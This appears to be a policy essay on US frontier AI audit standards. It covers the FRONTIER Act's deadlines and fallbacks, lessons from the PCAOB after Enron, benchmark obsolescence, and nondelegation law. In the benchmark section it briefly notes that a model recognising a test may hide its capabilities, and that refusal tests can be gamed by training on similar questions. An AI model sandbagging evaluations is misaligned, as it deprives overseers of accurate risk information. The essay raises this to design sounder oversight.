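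A companion review would be a difficult case under section 4(c). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor checking compliance would have to decide whether a plausible breach is a material deviation, or whether the breach must be more likely than not. The lower bar makes more sense for an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before anyone is sure.

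METR's access changed a great deal over these few weeks. METR based the October review solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. It also said that evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. A stated level of assurance would help readers distinguish these two kinds of review, which they can't do if they know only that "METR reviewed it."

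Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This is a good argument against detailed rules on what evidence is enough to rule out misalignment, but a weaker one against rules on independence, access and redactions, which would help investigators produce the evidence she wants. Publishing that evidence would also improve oversight, since outside scientists could see which evaluators were too friendly to companies. An early standard should leave auditors time to investigate questions they choose themselves, perhaps a fifth of each engagement, so that they don't only check the claims a company decided to make.

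### How Congress divided the work after Enron

American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Both had published false accounts that the same auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which divided the work among three bodies.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973, continued to write the accounting standards, which specify what a company's accounts must show. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write standards for the auditors who check those accounts, to inspect their work and to punish bad audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises both boards. It appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be accountants by profession, and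 approves that board's standards and budget. Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, fund both boards, so an accounting firm can't withhold money from an inspector that criticises it.

In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim standards, so audits could continue under familiar rules while the board wrote better ones. One of its own early standards, issued in 2004 for auditing companies' internal controls, was so expensive to follow that the board replaced it in 2007. Some interim standards stayed in force for many years. The board did not adopt a full replacement for the old rules on firms' quality control until 2024, and a year later it postponed the start to December 2026.

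An AI audit board would have no professional standards for frontier AI to adopt in this way, but it could start with a general one. ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to check non-financial information such as companies' emissions figures, covers planning, evidence and the wording of conclusions. It doesn't cover how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The board could adopt it in its first weeks and add the access and methods that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-2. This would give auditors a common starting point and let the board concentrate on the parts specific to AI.

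AI audit standards could also follow the rule in financial auditing that an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they want a fair procedure for settling disputes. Without such a rule, a developer that expects a bad finding may do better by withholding the evidence.

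### Whether inspections improved audits

The best evidence that inspection helps comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux published a comparison of auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study could check every audit against the company's true finances, but together they make a reasonable case for inspection.

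Oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it examined, a figure that fell to 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, but these results came two decades after inspections started.

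Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI audit board would recruit from an even smaller group of experts, so it should make its inspectors wait before joining an audit firm or a developer. It could also remove the need for secret lists by inspecting every audit every year, since there are so few large developers.

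Secure funding has not protected the PCAOB from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the measure dropped out of the budget bill in the Senate. The SEC's new chairman then asked the board's chair to resign. By early 2026 the SEC had appointed a new chair and three new members, and had approved a budget about 9 percent smaller than the previous year's. The board still inspects auditors and writes standards, but the politicians who control the SEC have shown how quickly they can change the board's direction. A drafter who wants an AI board to last could give its members fixed terms and require the supervising agency to publish a reason for removing any of them.

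### One body or two

The FRONTIER Act would make the Under Secretary responsible for both the minimum content of safety frameworks and the rules for licensed verifiers. A practical reason to combine these jobs is that the people who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities also know how an auditor should check such a test, and there are too few of them to staff two institutions easily.

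In 2024, David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising auditing methods as AI changes. They argued that issuing auditing standards without such a board could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and fall behind the technology. The PCAOB's experience with its interim standards supports their concern about outdated standards, but it also shows that a permanent board may not revise them promptly. The nonprofit overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose, modeled on the PCAOB, could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

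Neither proposal requires the audit board to decide how safe a model must be, and there are good reasons to leave that decision to another body. A body that writes both safety standards and audit standards may be tempted to require only what auditors can easily check, such as whether a company has a policy. It would also have to investigate its own work after a disaster. When a company's financial accounts turn out to be misleading, investigators can ask separately whether the accounting rules allowed it or the auditor missed it, and a different body is responsible for each. An audit board could also have basic rules on independence and access in place within months, while agreement on acceptable risk may take years.

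Having separate standard-setters leaves open who should carry out the audits. Based on a comparison of nine regimes, Stein and colleagues favour public involvement in safety-critical testing, but only for tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave tests run through an ordinary interface to private firms. Brundage and colleagues would let accredited private organisations lead audits at AAL-2, which already involve some access to internals. The two views are compatible if a private auditor leads the work and government testers run the most sensitive tests. The developer would then deal with one audit team, and the auditor would not need to hold the classified information that some biological and nuclear tests require.

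The best arrangement for a federal law would be an audit board that writes the process standards and inspects auditors. An Under Secretary would oversee the board, approve its standards, and separately set the required levels of safety and security. CAISI could lend technical staff to both. A small state that can't afford a new board could give the two jobs to separate units of one agency. Either way, the two jobs overlap, because a capability test is both a safety requirement and audit evidence, so the law has to settle who decides what. For biological weapons, for example, the Under Secretary could specify the tasks a developer must test and the score that triggers stronger safeguards, and the audit board could decide how many of those tasks the auditor must rerun.

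## Setting deadlines, fallbacks and review dates

A law that assigns each standard to the right body can still fail if its dates are badly set. It may require audits before there are standards to audit against, or delay audits until standards are finished, which may never happen. The statute therefore needs realistic deadlines, fallback rules that apply if a deadline is missed, and a way to revise the standards as models improve.

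### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

If the sponsors reintroduce the U.S. House of Representatives bill in the next Congress and it becomes law unchanged on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary will have 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to issue the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for IVOs. Large developers will have a year, until 1 March 2028, to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the Under Secretary issues the requirements on the day they are due, developers will have 186 days to write frameworks that meet them.

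Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, so the duty has no fixed date. The table assumes that officials need six months after issuing the rules to license an IVO.

| Step | Rules on time | Rules six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements and licensing rules | 28 August 2027 | 28 February 2028 |
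| Frameworks published and auditors hired | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Time to adapt frameworks to the rules | 186 days | 2 days |
| First review of the minimum requirements | by 28 August 2028 | by 28 February 2029 |
| First IVO licence (assumed) | 28 February 2028 | 28 August 2028 |
| Very large developers must have an IVO | 28 February 2029 | 28 August 2029 |
| First IVO report, at the latest | 28 August 2029 | 28 February 2030 |

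The bill counts the framework date from enactment, so it would not move if the rules were late, but the IVO dates would. If the rules were six months late, companies would have to write their frameworks without knowing the requirements, then rewrite them. The delay would also postpone the only outside judgement of whether the largest companies' safeguards are good enough.

Six months is an optimistic guess. A contested rule would probably take 19 to 28 months, so the requirements would arrive between October 2028 and July 2029. By then the frameworks would be 7 to 16 months old and the first audits might be finished. The bill has no fallback for that period.

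Some of its other dates are in the wrong order:

- Frameworks and auditors are due on the same day, so a new auditor may have no record of compliance to examine. Companies that already follow a similar framework under California law are an exception.
- The bill sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit.
- Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours from the day the bill becomes law, but the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the channel they must use.
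- The ban on new state requirements also applies immediately, a year before the federal framework and audit duties. Depending on how courts read "new", it could block the Illinois audits, which start two months before the federal ones.

Congress could fix most of this by counting each deadline from the step before it and adding a final deadline. Frameworks might be due 180 days after the requirements appear or on 1 March 2029, whichever comes first. If the requirements were on time, frameworks would be due on 24 February 2028. If the requirements were six months late, frameworks would be due on 26 August 2028, and companies would still have the full 180 days. The ban on state requirements could start when the matching federal duty does.

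### The White House Accord and the states

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an example of auditors coming first. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees all of it. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

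The signed text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors would therefore be due a month before the standards.

That month does little harm by itself, since an auditor can spend it negotiating access and commenting on drafts. A more serious problem is that each company writes its own standards and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January, so the committee may review standards that are a few days old.

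Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what makes an assessor independent. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. A company that signs an audit contract in December should at least leave room to widen the audit's scope once the standards exist.

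| Law or agreement | When an auditor or verifier must be in place | When a standard is due |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | 31 December 2026 | 31 January 2027, written by each company |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | no date |
| California SB 813 | no duty to hire one | 1 January 2028, for choosing verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted on 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 28 August 2027, for frameworks but not for compliance audits |

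Cooley advises companies to prepare well before the first Illinois audit cycle because governance structures that can withstand an audit take a long time to build. Companies will have to prepare without knowing what auditors will look for. California's criteria for choosing verifiers are due the day the Illinois audits begin, probably too late to help anyone plan the first audits.

California's order is more sensible, because the state must decide what makes a good verifier before relying on one, but it is slow. According to CalMatters, a verifier's annual reports start no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it. If the first designation comes on 1 January 2028, legislators will see the first report in 2029 at the earliest.

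### How often agencies miss their deadlines

American agencies miss statutory deadlines so often that drafters should expect it. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only 14 percent of the deadlines in environmental laws.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is a more recent case. According to counts by the law firm Davis Polk, agencies had finished 107 of the 279 rules due by July 2013, or 38 percent. Two years later, they had finished 247 of the 390 rules the Act required, or 63 percent. A rule on bankers' bonuses was due in April 2011, and agencies were still proposing new versions of it in 2024.

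The FRONTIER Act requires only a few rules, while Dodd-Frank required hundreds at once. But the financial regulators implementing Dodd-Frank already had thousands of experienced staff, and the Under Secretary would start with none.

In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell studied federal rulemaking records and found that deadlines made agencies somewhat faster. They also found that agencies working to a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comment. This is a drawback for AI standards, because outside researchers and developers know things that officials don't.

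A deadline of 180 days is therefore reasonable for a short, temporary text but unrealistic for a full standard. Congress could set separate dates, perhaps six months for basic rules on auditors' independence and access, 18 months for security and two years for safety. It could also require the agency to publish a proposal halfway through, so everyone can see early whether the work is on schedule.

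### What a court can do about a missed deadline

Federal law lets a court order an agency to take an action it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The court can set a new deadline, but it can't write the standard itself.

The food safety law that President Obama signed in January 2011 shows how long this takes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until July 2012 to issue rules on preventing contamination in food factories. It missed the deadline, and the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued that August. In 2013 a judge in California ruled that the FDA had broken the law. The judge set a new timetable, which the two sides later renegotiated. The main rule appeared in September 2015, more than three years late. With the same delay, the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would appear in November 2030.

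Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce deadlines. The FDA once had 180 days to decide on each generic drug application but routinely took longer. In 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to order faster decisions for one manufacturer because that would only push its competitors back in the queue. An Under Secretary with a small staff could similarly argue that an order to finish one standard would delay the others.

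Enforcing a deadline in court also requires someone to sue. A developer that is content without standards has no reason to sue, and a public interest group may struggle to show that the delay has harmed it. The statute could name parties who may sue, such as the state attorneys general who opt in to enforcement.

A standard issued after its deadline is usually still valid. In 2003 the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration keep assigning retired miners to coal companies after a statutory deadline had passed, because Congress hadn't specified any consequence for missing it. This rule protects the public from losing a standard because officials were slow, but officials also face no penalty for being late. If Congress wants a missed deadline to have consequences, it has to write them into the law.

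### What should apply in the meantime

Suppose the Under Secretary has not issued a rule on protecting model weights by 1 March 2028. Congress could have planned for this in several ways.

The statute could order officials to issue a short interim standard within 90 days, without taking public comments first. The standard might require developers to keep a list of every copy of their model weights, limit how many staff can make copies, and hire outsiders each year to try to steal the weights. These measures would be useful immediately, and few security engineers would object to them.

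Temporary rules tend to last, as the audit profession's interim standards did. A December 2012 Government Accountability Office report examined a sample of 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. Agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77 of these rules but had never responded to the comments on 26 of them. A drafter can reduce this risk by making the interim standard stricter over time. For example, developers might at first have to stop only opportunistic thieves, then also criminal gangs and disloyal employees if the agency has not replaced the standard after 18 months. Companies that want a more carefully tailored rule would then have a reason to help the agency finish it.

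The law could use a private text as the default, making RAND's level 3 compulsory until the agency issues its own standard. That would give auditors a list of concrete measures from the first day. But RAND did not write its levels as a compliance regime, so auditors would disagree about what counts as meeting them. Developers would also have less to fear from a delay in the agency's standard if the default suited them. The toy safety law can rely on automatic updates because its agency has experts who review each one. An AI office that is understaffed and behind schedule might not have those experts.

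A statute can include a strict rule that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, which lawyers call a hammer. In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying various kinds of hazardous waste after certain dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards. The ban on untreated solvents was due to start on 8 November 1986, and the EPA published its standards the day before. It finished the standards for the last group of wastes in 1990, the year the law required. The EPA's record on these deadlines was far better than usual, probably because waste companies needed the standards to stay in business and pressed the agency to finish.

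If the AI standards are late, the fallback could be a demanding but achievable requirement, such as withstanding an outside team's attempt to steal the model's weights. This would put pressure on companies and officials without giving officials the power to block releases. A ban on releasing new frontier models until the standards exist would be a mistake, because an administration could then stop every release by doing nothing. AI companies would also lack the alternatives open to the waste companies, which could store or treat their waste in other ways.

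Congress used a milder version for food labels. Under a 1990 law, the FDA's proposed rules on nutrition labels would become final automatically if the agency missed its November 1992 deadline. It did, and the proposals were final until the finished rules replaced them in January 1993. This works well if the agency has already published a good proposal. In case it hasn't published one, the statute also needs a deadline for the proposal and a fallback text.

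**The duty can start when the standard is published.** This is fair to companies because they never have to comply with a text they haven't seen, but it lets an agency cancel the duty by never publishing. Dodd-Frank required lenders to collect data on their loans to small businesses, but in 2011 the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that they need not start until it had written the rules. It finished the rules in March 2023, after a lawsuit.

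The FRONTIER Act's IVO duty has the same flaw. It might never start, because the Under Secretary has to write licensing rules by a certain date but never has to license anyone. The EU settled on fixed dates when its own standards were late. Congress could start the duty a year after the first licence or on 1 March 2029, whichever comes first.

If no IVO had a licence by then, government examiners could do the assessments, as they would under ARI's plan. That plan would let private verifiers take over part of the work only in subjects, such as cyberattacks, where an official had certified that enough of them were ready. Even then, the government would keep doing a share of the examinations in every subject so that its staff stayed competent. Government examiners are the most dependable fallback, but only if Congress funds them before they are needed.

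ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years (1 March 2036 on the assumed calendar) unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office would review each part before then. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a design that may have failed, but the public loses its protection if Congress merely runs out of time. In July 2023 Congress let a programme of security standards for high-risk chemical plants lapse, and the government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 sites. Two years later Congress still had not renewed the programme.

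The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state requirements is a better candidate for expiry. Developers value the ban, so they would have a reason to press Congress to review the law on time. If Congress didn't, the safety duties would still continue.

While standards are missing, the Secretary of Commerce could still use the bill's emergency orders to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Covering a six-month gap would take an initial order, a final order and a renewal, which together last up to 225 days. But each order would apply only to a particular company's models, so it couldn't replace a general standard. Late technical work would also weaken a check on this power, because the Secretary wouldn't have to prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order if the department hadn't yet published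 relevant methods.

### Testing a yearly review against eight months of progress

The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish the results, although it does for reviews of the computing and spending thresholds. Congress should add that requirement, because an official who decides to change nothing should have to explain why.

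Reviews can be late too. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a new ozone standard in 1979 and did not finish the next review until 1993, after another lawsuit.

Frontier AI can advance so quickly that even a review completed on time seems slow. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. About eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent. This shows how quickly a benchmark can stop distinguishing the best models, although the test doesn't measure danger.

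Suppose a regulation had named ARC-AGI-3 at its launch as the test for deciding which models need stronger safeguards. The first yearly review would come in March 2027, four months after a model had reached the maximum score. If replacing the test then took 19 to 28 months, the new one would apply between October 2028 and July 2029. The old test would have been in force for 31 to 40 months but informative at the top of the scale for only the first eight (20 to 26 percent of the time). Monthly reviews would barely help, because changing the rule causes most of the delay.

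Developers can move much faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can change its framework immediately and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. If the minimum requirements are out of date, the developer's framework may contain the only current safety measures, and the developer can remove them.

### Naming a benchmark or an outcome

A regulation on biological weapons could name a benchmark and a score, or it could name an outcome, for instance that a model must not enable someone with a biology degree to make a dangerous pathogen they could not otherwise make.

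A benchmark is easier to audit because everyone runs the same test, but a model's score can depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. If a regulation required extra safeguards for scores above 80 percent, the model would need them under the first setup but not the second. A rule that names a benchmark therefore also has to specify the tools, instructions and number of attempts the model gets.

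An outdated benchmark fails more badly when a high score allows a release than when it triggers stronger safeguards. If a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge triggers safeguards, then once every new model scores 100 percent, every new model gets them. The rule still protects people, though it can no longer identify the most dangerous model. But if a high score on a test of refusing dangerous requests allows a release, developers can train their models on similar questions until they all pass, and the rule may allow dangerous models to be released. Regulators should therefore be much more reluctant to fix a benchmark in a rule when a high score allows a release. Tests that trigger safeguards can also fail, because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

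A required outcome, like any broad principle, remains valid when the tests change, but two auditors could test for it differently and disagree about whether a model passes.

The two approaches work best together. The regulation would state the outcome, and a separate list would name the tests that officials currently accept as evidence. Each test would leave the list after 12 months, or earlier if models from two developers scored above 90 percent, unless officials confirmed that it was still informative. If no replacement was ready, the developer would have to prove another way that its model met the outcome. Companies would then have a reason to help develop the next test, because a missed review date would make compliance harder instead of leaving them with an easy test.

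The list needs a fast procedure, and officials need to know when to use it. ARI warns that automated AI research could move faster than any fixed cycle of standards. It proposes that developers report quarterly and also notify the government within four business days of discovering a major change in how far they have automated their research. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the four-day notice, but it ordinarily requires large developers to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. Congress could require an early review of the tests whenever one of these summaries or a serious incident revealed a danger that the currently listed tests don't measure.

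## Keeping the delegation within constitutional and administrative law

A developer that dislikes a frontier AI standard can ask a court to strike down the law that authorized it. If an agency wrote the standard, the developer will argue that Congress gave away too much of its power. If a private body wrote it, the developer will argue that Congress gave public power to people voters cannot remove. Federal courts nearly always reject the first argument but have sometimes accepted the second, so who writes a standard affects how likely it is to survive.

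### What Congress can leave to an agency

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress alone. Congress can still let an agency fill in the details of a statute if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), courts ask whether Congress has made clear both the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority.

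This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down provisions for failing it in only two cases, both decided in 1935 and about the same law. In 2001 the Court unanimously upheld a Clean Air Act clause requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". An AI law would similarly have an agency choose a level of safety that Congress has described in words instead of numbers.

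Opponents of delegation hoped that the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would make the test stricter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes, and the challengers objected that Congress had set no limit on how much it could collect. The Court held by six votes to three that an instruction to collect what was "sufficient" for services described in the statute was enough of a limit. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear a case about refrigerants that gave it another chance to change the test, as Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports.

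The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, though section 3(b) lists the subjects that the minimum requirements for frameworks must address without saying how strict those requirements should be. The bill's test of whether benefits outweigh risks applies to the private verifiers' assessments, not to these requirements. A court could find an intelligible principle in the bill's definition of a framework, which refers to protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Congress could remove the doubt by telling the Under Secretary to set the requirements at the level needed to protect the public from catastrophic risk, taking account of the evidence and the cost.

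Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency decision of vast economic and political significance. The Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that this doctrine helps explain why the Court felt no need to tighten the older test. The FRONTIER Act easily covers a rule on how to guard model weights, but a rule barring companies from releasing frontier models without the Under Secretary's approval would be at serious risk of being struck down, because the bill never mentions such a power.

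### Who can hold the power

The Constitution also governs how officials who exercise significant federal authority are appointed. The president must nominate the most senior officers for Senate approval, but Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a senior officer. The FRONTIER Act uses this exception to have the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary.

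In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a panel of outside experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments health insurers must cover. Its members were inferior officers because the health secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. The FRONTIER Act should expressly give the Secretary of Commerce the same two powers over the Under Secretary. If Congress added an audit board overseen by the Under Secretary, the Secretary would have to appoint its members, since an under secretary is not the head of a department.

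Congress has little room to protect such officials from politics. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that had secured the independence of regulatory agencies (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). Fixed terms might therefore not protect an audit board's members from early dismissal. A duty to publish the reasons for a dismissal is more likely to survive a legal challenge, because it leaves the power to dismiss intact.

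### What Congress can leave to a private body

The leading case against private rule-making is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had made the wages and hours that the largest coal producers negotiated with miners binding on smaller producers in the same district. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing would raise the same problem if a law made its standards binding on their competitors without any official's approval.

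Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), finding the boards acceptable because they worked under the commission.

An official's approval does not always make privately written standards constitutional, however. One of the two provisions the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 let trade groups write codes of fair competition for the president to approve. The Court rejected it partly because Congress had given the president almost no guidance on which codes to accept. A clause that requires agency approval of private standards therefore also needs an intelligible principle to guide the agency's decision.

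*Consumers' Research* applied the coal cases to a private nonprofit that the FCC relies on to estimate how much money the telephone subsidies will need. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court replied that it was enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". It also noted that the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections.

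### The horseracing and FINRA cases

A law Congress passed in 2020 tested how far this reasoning goes. It authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight. Horse owners' groups and several states sued.

At first the FTC could check the Authority's rules against the statute but could not change them. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent v. Black* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this unconstitutionally gave a private body "the last word". Within weeks Congress let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted that the amendment had fixed the problem with rule-making, but it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers.

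After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts, which split. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* in December 2025. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its earlier decision, concluding that *Consumers' Research* did not affect that decision.

The two courts disagree about when the FTC must supervise the Authority. The Authority can investigate, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first, although the FTC can later reverse a penalty. The Fifth Circuit considered later review too late, since a penalty takes effect at once unless an official suspends it, and a frightened owner may settle before anyone reviews the case. The Sixth Circuit thought later review could be enough, and added that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acts. Because the challengers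 had attacked the law as a whole, the Sixth Circuit also required them to show that no application of it could be valid. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers in a challenge of the same kind, and the federal government argues that the court disregarded the Supreme Court's limits on such challenges.

Oklahoma and its allies petitioned the Supreme Court on 15 May, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026), and the federal government has also asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that both petitions were pending on 8 September. Berry (2026) raises another objection for the Cato Institute in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way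 as federal officers.

FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms, has lost less in court. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm may go out of business before it wins its appeal. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) stresses that the ruling was narrow and left FINRA's wider authority alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, after the Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle" for the larger questions (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims as inadequately pleaded and said that its demand for a jury trial belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg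 Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). FINRA still operates, but without a final ruling that its structure is constitutional.

As a working rule, the private body should propose, and an agency with real power to refuse or change the proposal should decide. Given the Alpine and horseracing cases, an official should also be able to step in before a private decision seriously damages a company. Drafting for the stricter Fifth Circuit is sensible whatever the Supreme Court does, because SpaceX, which owns xAI, is headquartered in Texas and could bring a challenge there.

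### Four clauses for model weights

Suppose Congress wants large developers to protect their model weights and is choosing among four clauses.

| Clause | What the law would say | Who has the last word | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency writes | the Under Secretary shall set the required protection by regulation | the agency | lowest |
| Agency approves | developers shall meet a private standard once the Under Secretary has approved it, with or without changes | the agency | low |
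| Verifier decides | a developer complies if a licensed verifier, using its own method, finds its weights adequately protected | the verifier, unless an official can review the finding | moderate to high |
| Current edition | developers shall meet a private standard as revised from time to time | the private body | highest |

The first clause is safest because it raises only the question of whether the statute gives the agency enough guidance, and agencies almost always win on that question. A developer could still challenge a particular regulation as badly reasoned, but would be very unlikely to get the statute struck down.

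Agency approval is nearly as safe. The main uncertainty is whether the power to refuse a standard is enough or the agency must also be able to rewrite it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can send back a grid standard but cannot write its own version, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that the power to refuse is enough. But in 2022 the Fifth Circuit treated it as important that the FTC could not modify the horseracing rules. Giving the Under Secretary both powers has no downside and satisfies either view.

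Approval by silence is harder to classify. Revisions of the toy safety standard become law unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects, and a challenger could argue that silence is not an agency decision. The government could respond that the FCC's rules treat the nonprofit's projections as approved after 14 days without action, and that the Court upheld that system. But a rule on how to guard model weights is more like legislation than an estimate of next quarter's costs is. An AI law could keep the process fast and avoid most of the legal risk by requiring the Under Secretary to sign a one-page order before each revision takes effect.

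The legal risk of letting a licensed verifier decide depends on what happens after its verdict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary approves each verifier's plan in advance, the verifier reports to the government, and only public officials can seek penalties. That arrangement is fairly safe. It would become much riskier if an unfavorable report automatically blocked a release, because the company could lose months of revenue before any official looked at the evidence. The law should have the verifier recommend a restriction and the Under Secretary order it, within days if the danger is urgent.

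The bill is also weak on how verifiers update their tests. Each verifier's plan must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with technology. If the Under Secretary approves that process once and the verifier then changes its tests freely, a private body is revising the standard on its own. A short clause could require the verifier to submit significant changes for approval.

The current-edition clause is the most vulnerable to challenge because no official can reject a new edition before it becomes binding. Its defenders can cite the United States Pharmacopeia, but measuring purity involves fewer policy choices than deciding which spies a company must be able to stop. If developers ran the committee, the clause would also resemble the arrangement in *Carter Coal*. A court would probably leave in force the edition that existed when Congress voted, since legislators could have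 read it. The statute should expressly keep that edition in force if a court rejects later ones, so that auditors still have a text to use.

### Who decides what "acceptable" means

Even when a delegation is valid, parties can dispute what the statute means. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive.

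The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's "anticipated benefits" against its catastrophic risk. Suppose the Under Secretary counts only benefits beyond those of models already on sale, and a developer sues, arguing that all of its model's benefits count. Before 2024, the Under Secretary would have won if the reading was reasonable. Now the judge would choose the better reading, and for some models that choice would determine whether the safeguards were adequate.

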